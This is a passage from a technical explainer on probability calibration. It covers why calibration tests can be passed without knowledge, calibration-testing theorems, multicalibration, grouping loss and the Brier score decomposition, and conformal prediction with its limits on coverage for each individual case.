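| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The useless method has by far the best ECE and doesn't lower accuracy. Its smoothed ECE is also low, at 0.002, so binning doesn't explain the result. Only the two proper scores got worse, and most of the increase in log loss comes from how the method divides the leftover probability evenly among the other 999 classes. Whenever the classifier is wrong, the true class gets a probability of only about 0.00015. A more direct check, which Chidambaram and Ge also mention, is whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which a constant confidence can't do.

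Chidambaram and Ge say that many influential papers report little besides ECE and accuracy. They want every new paper on calibration to include a proper score, though they don't dispute the earlier papers' findings, many of which other researchers have since confirmed.

### Passing without telling cases apart

With two outcomes, always predicting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, also passes the test, as model A does. More generally, anyone can group cases by any feature and predict the event's frequency in each group. For example, a clinic could group its patients by the first letter of their surnames. If the frequencies stayed stable, its predictions would be calibrated but would contain no information about any patient's bones.

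Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. The first forecaster says 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even ones, and the second says 50 percent every day. Both have a calibration error of zero in the long run, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even ones, fails the calibration test but has a lower Brier score than the second, at 0.0625. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

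These forecasters at least need frequencies that hold still. A series of theoretical results beginning in 1982 removed even that requirement.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to pass

Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every evening and learns the outcome the next day. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts come from one overall probability distribution. Suppose someone selects days by a rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as choosing days with a forecast near 30 percent or days after rain. Dawid proved that if the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days shrinking to zero.

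The proof treats each day's forecast error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast, as the result of a bet. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, every bet is fair, because the expected error given everything known so far is zero. The average result of a long run of fair bets with limited stakes tends to zero. This still holds when a rule selects which days to count, as long as it selects each day before that day's outcome is known.

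Dawid thought this destructive for the theory of coherence, although it sounds reassuring. Suppose a forecaster names a median for each day's maximum temperature, and over many days 80 percent of the temperatures turn out higher. Any sensible person would adjust the forecasts. But a coherent forecaster considers the days independent, each with a one-half chance of exceeding its median, and has to dismiss the record as a coincidence. Correcting later forecasts in light of it would be incoherent. Dawid advised correcting them anyway and treating one's own probabilities like a medical diagnosis system, which its users modify or discard when it stops working.

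Joseph Kadane, in a published comment, accepted Dawid's theorem but did not find it alarming. To have the distribution that Dawid describes, a forecaster would have to anticipate every future observation and discovery and say in advance how to respond to each, which nobody can do. Kadane also pointed out that coherence is a very mild requirement, which even someone who is sure that it will rain on all odd-numbered days can meet. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, add that forecasters are guaranteed to expect to be calibrated only if they know all previous outcomes.

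A forecaster's confidence in their own calibration is not evidence that they are calibrated. Someone who believes it rains on odd-numbered days expects to pass a calibration test just as firmly as the best meteorologist does.

### Passing on any sequence

Dawid wondered whether some coherent forecaster might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can be. Oakes imagined weather that depends on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most one half, the chance of rain is x + 1/2, and otherwise it is 1 − x. After a forecast of 0.3 the chance of rain is 0.8, and after 0.9 it is 0.1. No forecast equals the resulting chance, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every forecast value that keeps recurring.

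In an even simpler version, no deterministic method, meaning one that computes a single forecast from the past, can be calibrated. If it rains whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and never otherwise, the calibration error is at least 0.5.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who chooses each forecast partly by chance can make the forecasts match the observed frequencies as closely as desired, on any sequence of events. The forecaster doesn't need a theory of the weather or have to assume that the future resembles the past. The result holds even if an opponent chooses the weather, as long as the opponent can't see each random choice in advance.

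One proof, which Foster and Vohra sketch in their later survey, treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster, who tries to keep the calibration error low, and an opponent, who tries to raise it. The forecaster may announce only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. Suppose the opponent has to reveal a plan, which may involve chance. The forecaster could then work out the true probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed value. Over enough days the error would be small. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who may randomise in a finite two-player game of pure conflict can guarantee the same result without seeing the other's plan. So the forecaster must have a random strategy that keeps the error small against every plan.

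Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives a more concrete method. For each allowed forecast, the forecaster keeps a running tally of the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number expected. Suppose it rained on six of the ten days when the forecast was 0.4, for a tally of +2, and on four of the ten days when it was 0.5, for a tally of −1. Rain tomorrow would worsen the first tally and improve the second, and a dry day would do the reverse. The forecaster therefore says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, so that the two tallies balance (1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1).

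Multiplying the chosen forecast's tally by tomorrow's error shows the effect on the record, which gets worse if the result is positive. If it rains, the expected result is 1/3 × 2 × 0.6 − 2/3 × 1 × 0.5, or about 0.07. If it stays dry, the expected result is −1/3 × 2 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 1 × 0.5, also about 0.07. This small remainder comes from the gap between 0.4 and 0.5, so a finer scale reduces it. If some tally is exactly zero, the forecaster can use that forecast. Otherwise, two such neighbouring values always exist. The tally at 0 can't be negative and the tally at 1 can't be positive, so the sign must change somewhere between them. A slight variant of the method guarantees a long-run error of at most 0.05 with forecasts in tenths and 0.005 with forecasts in hundredths.

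Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the method only repairs the past record and never predicts anything.

### A pass as evidence of knowledge

So a long record of good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra report a result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni that extends this problem to other tests. If a test ends after a finite number of days and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, some random forecasting method can pass it almost as reliably without any knowledge of the subject. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a secret choice among such tests is itself a test of this kind.

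One way around this is to limit the forecaster's computing power. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring numbers efficiently, which researchers widely believe to be infeasible on ordinary computers. Another way is to compare forecasters. In a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, each forecaster must be calibrated on the days when a rival made a given prediction. In the example of alternating rain, the forecaster who always says 50 percent would fail, because it rains on every day the rival says 100 percent and on no others.

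These theorems give little reason to doubt an ordinary medical model that passes a calibration test. The random methods need to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, and a fixed classifier doesn't get that feedback. If a fixed model passes on held-out scans, it has learned at least some frequencies that carry over to new patients. The realistic worry is that it has learned only the base rate, or the base rates of a few broad groups. The theorems matter more for forecasters who update after every outcome, as people and some automated systems do. Foster and Hart suggest that the theorems may partly explain why good calibration is so common among election forecasters and betting markets, though they don't claim that anyone consciously uses such a method.

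### Are calibrated beliefs good beliefs?

Philosophers have also argued over what makes a degree of belief a good one. A plain belief that it will rain is right if it rains, but a 70 percent belief in rain can't be right in that sense, whatever the weather. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, proposed judging degrees of belief against frequencies and used this standard to justify the laws of probability. Frequencies must obey those laws, since the fractions of rainy and dry days add up to 1. Someone who gives 60 percent to rain and 60 percent to no rain every day can't be calibrated however often it rains, because exactly half of those statements will be true. On this view, degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because otherwise they couldn't match the frequencies even in principle.

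Teddy Seidenfeld raised several objections in 1985. One is that long-run calibration can't favour one coherent forecaster over another in advance, since by Dawid's theorem each is certain that they will pass. Another is that a short-run calibration score rewards people for hiding what they know. In a sample of ten scans from the clinic, five of each type, model B's probabilities are exactly right, but with so few scans per group the observed frequencies will often differ from them, and the expected squared gap is 0.018. Model A says 0.5 for all ten scans, so the chance deviations partly average out and the expected squared gap is 0.009. A doctor paid by this score would therefore do better to say 0.5 every time, even if they knew everything that model B knows.

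Another objection, made in *The calibration question* (1984), is that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. The paper treats calibration as a feature of a person's opinions as a whole. To take an extreme case, someone who gives 50 percent to every statement and also to its denial is perfectly calibrated whatever the facts are, because exactly one statement in each pair is true.

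In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce concluded that beliefs should be judged by their accuracy, meaning how close they are to the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Calibration can get worse as beliefs get closer to the truth. If it rains today and not tomorrow, changing the forecasts from 50 percent for both days to 90 and 10 percent brings both closer to what happens, but they are no longer perfectly calibrated. Joyce also replaced van Fraassen's defence of the laws of probability with one based on accuracy. If someone gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whatever the weather. With 0.5 for each, they would add up to 0.50. Joyce showed that any beliefs that break the laws of probability have an alternative like this, which is more accurate in every possible case.

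The main weak point in Joyce's argument is the choice of score. If one adds up the plain distances instead of their squares, both sets of beliefs score exactly 1 and the advantage disappears. One reason to reject plain distance is that a person who thinks rain is 60 percent likely would expect to score best by announcing 100 percent. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score don't have this defect. But anyone who requires a score to reward honest probabilities has assumed some of what the argument was supposed to establish.

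Calibration still has a good defence, though a more modest one than van Fraassen's. Accuracy scores are hard to interpret in isolation. A Brier score of 0.09 is the best possible in the clinic but would be terrible where the X-rays made every diagnosis certain. Foster and Vohra make this point about log loss. A tester would have to know beforehand how random the events are to tell whether a forecaster has reached the best achievable score. Proper scores are therefore good for comparing two forecasters but not for checking one alone, whereas calibration error has a fixed target of zero.

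Calibration also lets people act on a forecast without first studying its record, as the bank does when it sets its cut-off before it has any data on defaults. Foster and Hart (2021) describe an online retailer whose old sales forecasts were not calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to buy more than the forecast amount. When the company switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped over-ordering.

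Forecasters can also become calibrated without losing any knowledge. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, on any sequence, this improves the Brier score by at least the original calibration error and keeps whatever skill the forecaster had in sorting the days. A forecaster who stays badly calibrated is therefore less accurate than they could be. So calibration is a reasonable minimum requirement, but accuracy is the better overall standard, because only measures of accuracy penalize model A.

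### Calibration within many groups

The other reply is to demand more of calibration. A model can be calibrated overall and still overstate the risk for one group of patients while understating it for another. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration inside every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. For each group S and each prediction p,

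P(Y = 1 | prediction = p, case in S) = p,

up to a small tolerance. The groups might be women, patients over 70, women over 70, or any set that a simple program can pick out from the inputs.

A model can reach this standard by repeated correction. At each step, the modeler finds a group and a prediction value where the observed frequency differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance, then shifts those predictions by the gap. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of cases involved times the square of the gap. The score can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

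Model A shows how much stronger this requirement is. If the collection includes type P scans, the test finds a frequency of 0.9 where the model predicts 0.5, and the correction raises those predictions to 0.9. The remaining scans have a frequency of 0.1, so a second correction lowers their predictions from 0.5 to 0.1. Each correction moves half the predictions by 0.4, which lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08, first from 0.25 to 0.17 and then to 0.09. The result is model B. If the collection contains only groups based on surnames, model A passes and its predictions stay at 0.5.

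How much a passed calibration test shows depends on which groups it checks. Foster and Vohra illustrate this with a pattern of two dry days followed by two wet ones, repeated forever. A constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated overall, on odd days alone and on even days alone. It fails on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Checking more groups catches more patterns but requires more labelled cases. Twenty non-overlapping groups, with ten bins each and 100 cases per bin, require 20,000.

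Even then, a pass doesn't prove that the forecaster knew anything at the outset. Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a random method can eventually pass every check that a computer could run on past outcomes and forecasts. But this is less damaging than the original result, because the method can't pass by lumping unlike days together. To pass the check on days that follow two dry ones, its forecasts for those days have to approach 100 percent, so it must in effect learn the pattern. The guarantee covers only the record so far, and the method may take a very long time to pass.

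## Measuring what a calibrated prediction says about the individual case

A model can pass every calibration check that a clinic has the data to run and still give many patients a probability far from their own chance of needing a cast. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, combines this gap with miscalibration and randomness in the outcomes, but a few lines of algebra can separate the three.

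### Splitting the Brier score

The model's prediction is p, and the outcome Y is 1 or 0. The patient's true chance of the event given the model's inputs is t, and the frequency of the event among all cases with prediction p is f. For model A, p and f are both 0.5 on every scan, while t is 0.9 or 0.1.

The prediction error is Y − p = (Y − t) + (t − p), so

(Y − p)² = (Y − t)² + 2(Y − t)(t − p) + (t − p)².

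Among patients with identical inputs, t and p do not vary and Y averages t. The middle term therefore averages zero, and (Y − t)² averages t(1 − t), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with chance t. The remaining term, (t − p)², splits in the same way, because t − p = (t − f) + (f − p). Among patients with the same prediction, p and f do not vary and t averages f, so the cross term again averages zero. This leaves

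Brier score = average of (f − p)² + average of (t − f)² + average of t(1 − t).

The calibration loss is the average of (f − p)², the squared gap between the observed frequency and the stated probability. The grouping loss is the average of (t − f)², which measures how much the true chances vary among cases that get the same prediction. The irreducible loss is the average of t(1 − t), the randomness that would remain for someone who knew every patient's true chance.

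Model A's grouping loss is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 on type P scans and (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16 on type Q scans. The irreducible loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both types, whichever model the clinic uses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0.16 | 0 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.09 |

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses the same chances and constant forecast as an example and extends the split to every proper scoring rule. With the log loss, model A's score of 0.693 consists of 0.368 for grouping and 0.325 for noise. In information theory, the 0.368 is also the amount of information about the outcome that is in the scan but not in the prediction.

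Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, credits Murphy and Winkler with observing in 1977 that predictions can match the frequencies and still differ from the true chances. Kull and Flach later named this difference "grouping loss". Tasche thinks "information gap loss" would also be a good name, since the loss comes from information in the inputs that the model doesn't use.

### Ranking cases

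The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who needs a cast gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Model A ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. With model B, 90 percent of the patients who need a cast have a score of 0.9, and 90 percent of those who don't have a score of 0.1. A random pair with one patient from each group is in the right order with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and tied with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

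AUROC is easy to compute because it needs only predictions and outcomes. As with the Brier score, however, the best achievable value depends on the data. No model that receives only these scans can score above 0.9, but a clinic that saw only the 0.9 couldn't tell it was the maximum.

A model can also have a low AUROC and zero grouping loss. Suppose a faulty program swaps model B's outputs, so that type P scans get 0.1 and type Q scans get 0.9. The AUROC drops to 0.1, but the grouping loss is still zero because the two types get different numbers. The extra error is all calibration loss, which anyone with labelled scans could remove by swapping the numbers back. Zero grouping loss requires only that cases with different chances get different scores, but a high AUROC requires the scores to be in the right order. A score that always rises with the true chance meets both conditions, which is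 why Tasche treats having the same order as the true chances as a useful criterion for avoiding grouping loss.

### Variation captured and variation missed

Murphy's decomposition of 1973 starts from the base rate b, the overall frequency of the event:

Brier score = b(1 − b) − average of (f − b)² + average of (f − p)².

Murphy called these terms uncertainty, resolution and reliability. Reliability is calibration loss. The uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both models, since half the clinic's patients need a cast. Model A has a resolution of zero, so its score stays at 0.25. Model B has a resolution of 0.4² = 0.16, which lowers its score to 0.09.

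Resolution is the variance in true chances that the predictions capture, and grouping loss is the variance they miss. They add up to the total variance of the true chances, which is the same for every model with the same inputs. In the clinic this total is 0.16, and it is all grouping loss for model A and all resolution for model B.

Anyone with a record of predictions and outcomes can estimate resolution, so it is useful for comparing models. But it doesn't show how much a model could still improve. A resolution of 0.05 might be all that the inputs allow or only a small part of it. Grouping loss would distinguish these cases, but it depends on the true probabilities, which nobody observes.

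### Why "irreducible" depends on the inputs

The irreducible loss depends on which inputs the model receives, so adding an input can lower it. Suppose the second X-ray from earlier shows without error which type P bones will heal without a cast. Given both images, the true chance of healing without a cast is 1 for 450 of the type P patients and 0 for the other 50. The irreducible loss for type P patients falls from 0.09 to zero, and the average over all 1,000 patients falls from 0.09 to 0.045.

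If the clinic takes the second X-ray but keeps using model B, which ignores it, the Brier score stays at 0.09. Half of that score counted as noise before the second X-ray and now counts as grouping loss.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado express this as a fourth term. Let w be the chance given the full state of the world, including facts that no one at the clinic measured. Then

average of t(1 − t) = average of (t − w)² + average of w(1 − w).

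The average of (t − w)² is variation that the inputs miss, and better inputs can reduce it. The average of w(1 − w) is noise that would remain even for someone who knew that full state.

### Estimating grouping loss

Each patient has only one outcome, so the clinic can't observe the true chance t directly. Two independent outcomes for each input would be enough to estimate the grouping loss. If two patients had identical scans, the probability that both needed a cast would be t². The grouping loss for cases with the same prediction is the average of t² minus f². For model A, this is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 − 0.25 = 0.16. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses pairs in a similar way, training models to predict two answers for each input to identify gaps in what they have learned. Most datasets have only one outcome per input, and the best result so far for those is a lower bound on the grouping loss.

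In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sort the cases into bins by prediction, as for ECE. Within each bin, they use half the data to fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that divides the cases into regions with different outcomes. They use the other half to measure the frequency of the event in each region. Suppose the cases with a prediction of 0.7 fall into two equal regions, with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8. Apart from sampling error, the grouping loss in that bin is then at least 0.1² = 0.01. It may be higher because the true chances can also vary inside a region, which the method doesn't detect.

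The estimate would be too high without two corrections. The first removes differences due to chance. If 500 scans all have a true chance of 0.5 and are split into 50 arbitrary regions of ten, the frequencies in the regions will differ by luck. Their average squared distance from the overall frequency will be about 0.025, although the real grouping loss is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate this amount from the size and frequency of each region and subtract it. The second correction removes differences due to binning. A bin from 0.5 to 1 mixes cases that the model did separate, say at 0.55 and 0.95, and differences between those cases aren't grouping loss. To remove them, Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a smooth calibration curve and subtract its variance within each bin.

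In simulations where the true chances were known, the corrected estimate came close to the real grouping loss once the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest using about 15 bins and a dozen or so cases per region.

A high estimate is much more informative than a low one. If the tree can split on the part of the image that distinguishes type P from type Q, the estimate will be model A's full grouping loss of 0.16, but if it can split only on surnames, the estimate will be zero, just as multicalibration with surname groups fails to detect the loss.

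### What the estimates found

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, looking at whether each network's top answer was correct. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, which recalibration did not remove. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one part of the input space and underconfident in another. Grouping loss could differ considerably between networks with similar accuracy. For example, ViT L-16 was slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt Tiny and had a lower estimated grouping loss.

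Corrupted photographs gave the same pattern, but ordinary ImageNet photographs showed little or no grouping loss. The researchers also trained BART, a language model, to judge statements such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics" for questions from Yahoo Answers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on those five and five new ones. They found grouping loss on the new topics but no evidence of it on the familiar ones.

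They conclude that grouping loss is stronger when the test data differ from the training data. The contrast is convincing because the same method found much more grouping loss on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. The near-zero results are less informative, since a lower bound can be close to zero when the real value isn't. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the study is evidence that the problem occurs, but not of how common it is in current models.

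Later work has made the estimates more useful but has not closed this gap. Perez-Lebel and colleagues wanted an upper bound, which would let a tester certify that a model has little grouping loss. In 2024, *Experts Don't Cheat* still described such a bound as difficult to obtain. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using the predictions of a more powerful reference model in place of the true probabilities. This gives an estimate of the grouping loss instead of a bound, but any error in the reference model carries over to the estimate, which can then be too high or too low.

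### How much harm grouping loss does

Grouping loss doesn't always lead to worse decisions. A calibrated classifier can have the best possible accuracy and still be wrong about every individual chance. Suppose it predicts 0.7 for every patient in a group where half have a true chance of 0.55 and half have 0.85. Anyone who treats patients when the chance is above 0.5 will make the right choice for all of them, but someone who uses a threshold of 0.6 will wrongly treat the half whose true chance is 0.55.

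In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel and colleagues work out how large the harm can be. As before, c is the loss from a false alarm and 1 − c the loss from a miss. Let G be the grouping loss among cases with the same prediction, and f the frequency of the event among them. If the user acts on f, so that miscalibration plays no part, the average regret in that group is at most

½ × (√(G + (f − c)²) − |f − c|).

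For model A with c = 0.5, the upper bound is ½ × √0.16 = 0.2. The lower bound equals G when f = c, so here it is 0.16. Each error counts as 0.5 at this value of c, so the bounds correspond to 320 and 400 extra errors per 1,000 scans, and model A makes 400.

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, then c = 0.1, the upper bound falls to about 0.08, and the actual regret is zero. Even type Q patients have a chance of 0.1, so treating everyone is as good as anything a doctor could do with model B. The same grouping loss of 0.16 that badly harms one user therefore does no harm to this one. Grouping loss matters most when f is close to the user's threshold.

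Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these formulas with six pre-trained language models on 14 hate-speech datasets, using 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. They wanted to know how much more a platform would gain from further training than from recalibration alone. Their estimate of the regret due to grouping explained about half the variation in this gain, while ECE, the Brier score and AUROC each explained at most a tenth. The actual gains tended to be larger than estimated, as expected when the estimate captures only part of the grouping loss.

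The regions can also be used to improve the predictions, by replacing each one with the frequency of the event among cases in the same bin and region. Like multicalibration, this would turn model A into model B if the tree found the two types. If the frequencies are exact, decisions based on the corrected predictions are no worse than those based on recalibrated ones, but very small regions give unreliable frequencies. In the hate-speech tests, the correction gained less than further training did but took much less computing time. The slowest alternative, training a new model on top of the old one, took about ten million times as much computing time as simple recalibration.

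### Intervals that are calibrated but too wide

Many predictions concern quantities, such as the number of weeks a bone takes to heal, and are given as a distribution or an interval. The usual test is coverage, which requires 90 percent intervals to contain the outcome 90 percent of the time. A forecaster can also pass this test while ignoring most of the available information.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation. Each of its 10,000 trials draws a mean from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. The first draw represents what an expert meteorologist could know about the current state of the atmosphere. An informed forecaster knows it and gives the correct distribution each time. A climatological forecaster knows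 only the long-run record and always gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The last column shows the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for forecasts of quantities, where lower scores are better. It is calculated by taking the Brier score of the forecast that the outcome will be at most y, then adding up these scores over all thresholds y.

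The climatological forecaster is the equivalent of model A for predicting quantities. Its 90 percent coverage is an average over very different situations. The interval from −2.33 to 2.33 contains the outcome 98 percent of the time when the mean is 0, but only about 63 percent of the time when the mean is 2. The informed forecaster's intervals have 90 percent coverage in both situations and are about 30 percent narrower.

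The third forecaster is based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. A supervisor picks one of three students at random to make each forecast. One sets the mean too high by 0.5, one sets it too low by 0.5, and one gets the mean right but makes the variance too large. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors nearly cancel, so the standard graphical check of calibration looks almost perfect.

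Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and interval width is a simple measure of it. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster's intervals could be narrow even if they rarely contain the outcome. Calibration therefore has to come first, and the best choice among calibrated forecasters is the one with the narrowest intervals.

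The principle is partly a conjecture. "Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness" proves that a climatological forecaster, who always gives the same calibrated distribution, can't be sharper than a forecaster who knows the true distributions. But it also constructs forecasters who meet one common definition of calibration and are sharper than the true distributions. The principle therefore needs a strict form of calibration, and the paper leaves open exactly how strict. A different condition, exceedance calibration, rules out the climatological forecaster but still allows some forecasters who are sharper than the true distributions, and the paper offers no obvious way to test it on data.

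Coverage alone often can't show which forecasting method is better. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 forecasts of wind speed at a site in the US Pacific Northwest, and the methods' 90 percent intervals covered 88.4, 89.2 and 90.4 percent of the observed speeds. A clear ranking emerged only when the comparison also included sharpness and proper scores.

Some measures combine coverage and width in one number. Wibbeke and colleagues compared the common measures for models that predict quantities and found that they often contradicted each other. One of the two they judged most dependable, the coverage width-based criterion, equals the average width divided by the range of the outcomes when coverage reaches its target. If coverage falls short, the score is multiplied by 1 + e^(η × shortfall), where the tester chooses η. This factor is at least 2, however small the shortfall.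 The informed forecaster's score would therefore double if the simulation gave 89.9 percent coverage instead of 90.0, which would make the climatological forecaster look better. Proper scores such as the CRPS don't have this jump.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way to obtain intervals with a guaranteed coverage. It works with any model, however bad, and needs no assumption about the shape of the data. Its simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe in four steps. For 90 percent intervals of healing time, they are:

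1. Divide the labelled patients into two groups and train a model on one of them.
2. For each patient in the other group, compute the absolute difference between the actual and the predicted healing time.
3. Sort these errors. With n held-out patients, take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it e.
4. For a new patient, report the predicted healing time plus or minus e.

With 99 held-out patients, e is the 90th smallest error. If e is two weeks and the model predicts six weeks for a new patient, the interval runs from four to eight weeks.

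The proof is short. Suppose the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, so that the order of the 100 patients carries no information. Then the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than e, is 90 percent. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

P(outcome is in the interval) ≥ 1 − α.

The method also works for labels if step 2 uses a different score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label. The output is then the set of all labels that score no worse than e. Suppose the clinic wants 80 percent coverage. With model B, the sets almost always contain one label, "cast" for type P and "no cast" for type Q, and are right 90 percent of the time. With model A, both labels always have the same score, so every set contains both. The guarantee holds for both models,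 but only model B's sets are useful to a doctor.

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, because even a bad score achieves the target coverage, but with sets too large to be useful. The clinic should therefore check the size of the sets as well as their coverage.

The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out samples. With 99 held-out patients, the intervals' long-run coverage will be between about 87 and 93 percent for roughly two in three such samples. With 999 patients, the range narrows to about 89 to 91 percent. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives new proofs that the split method can meet a coverage target with high probability over the choice of sample.

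### Why no method can promise coverage for each patient

Prediction intervals can achieve their guaranteed average accuracy and still be wrong for every patient in some group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who offers each patient an interval for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and whose intervals are right 95 percent of the time. If patients under 25 make up 5 percent of the total, the intervals could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and the average would still be 95 percent.

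A patient would want 95 percent coverage among people with exactly the same age, history and symptoms. Useless predictions can easily achieve this kind of coverage. For 90 percent coverage, a computer can ignore the scan and output the set of all possible labels with probability 0.9 and the empty set with probability 0.1. Its output then contains the right answer exactly 90 percent of the time, both on average and for each individual patient.

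Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input repeats, no method that works for every possible distribution of the data can do better than this. For every input, any such method must include each possible outcome at least 90 percent of the time. For a quantity such as healing time, the interval must be infinitely long at least 90 percent of the time.

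To see why, we can choose any scan and an absurd outcome, such as a healing time of 500 weeks, and imagine a world just like ours except that one patient in a billion has exactly this scan and takes exactly 500 weeks to heal. In that world, 500 weeks is the correct answer for this scan, so the method must include it at least 90 percent of the time. But a training set of a few thousand patients will almost never contain one of these rare patients, so the data will almost always look the same in both worlds. The method must therefore include 500 weeks almost as often in our world. As we make the rare patients rarer, this difference shrinks to zero, so the method must include 500 weeks at least 90 percent of the time in our world too. The same reasoning applies to every scan and outcome.

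By the theorem, a method that guarantees coverage for every data distribution must give uninformatively wide intervals even for the well-behaved ones. Researchers have known versions of this result since at least 2012, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives it in a different way. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for estimating the mean or median outcome for a given input.

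Barber and colleagues consider the weaker requirement of 95 percent coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least 10 percent of the population. Using 99.5 percent intervals for everyone meets it. Only 0.5 percent of patients then get a wrong interval, and even if they all belong to the same tenth of the population, they make up only 5 percent of it. These intervals will usually be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. The intervals have to be so wide because the requirement covers every subgroup of at least that size, including ones that no one would choose, such as an arbitrary collection of dissimilar patients.

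### Partial remedies

The clinic can get a useful guarantee by choosing in advance the groups it cares about. For example, it can divide patients into four age bands and carry out steps 3 and 4 separately in each, which gives at least 90 percent coverage in every band. Each band needs enough data of its own. A band with fewer than nine held-out patients gets an infinitely long interval, because the required position in the list is past the end. Barber and colleagues also allow overlapping groups, such as all patients within a certain distance of a given one, and show that the intervals must widen as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

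Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar method that guarantees coverage for each true label, which matters when one label is rare. If only 5 percent of patients need surgery, sets that never include "surgery" can still have 95 percent coverage overall. Setting a separate threshold for each label prevents this, as long as there are enough past examples of each.

Other methods keep the average guarantee and aim for more equal coverage across patients, without guaranteeing it. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) divides them into two families. In one, a model estimates how widely outcomes vary for each kind of patient, so that intervals are longer for unpredictable fractures than for simple ones. In the other, the method sets the interval's length by giving more weight to held-out patients who resemble the new one. Both can approach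 the right coverage for each patient as the data grow, if outcomes change smoothly between similar patients. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because smoothness is an assumption about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* instead relaxes the goal to something between average coverage and coverage for each patient.

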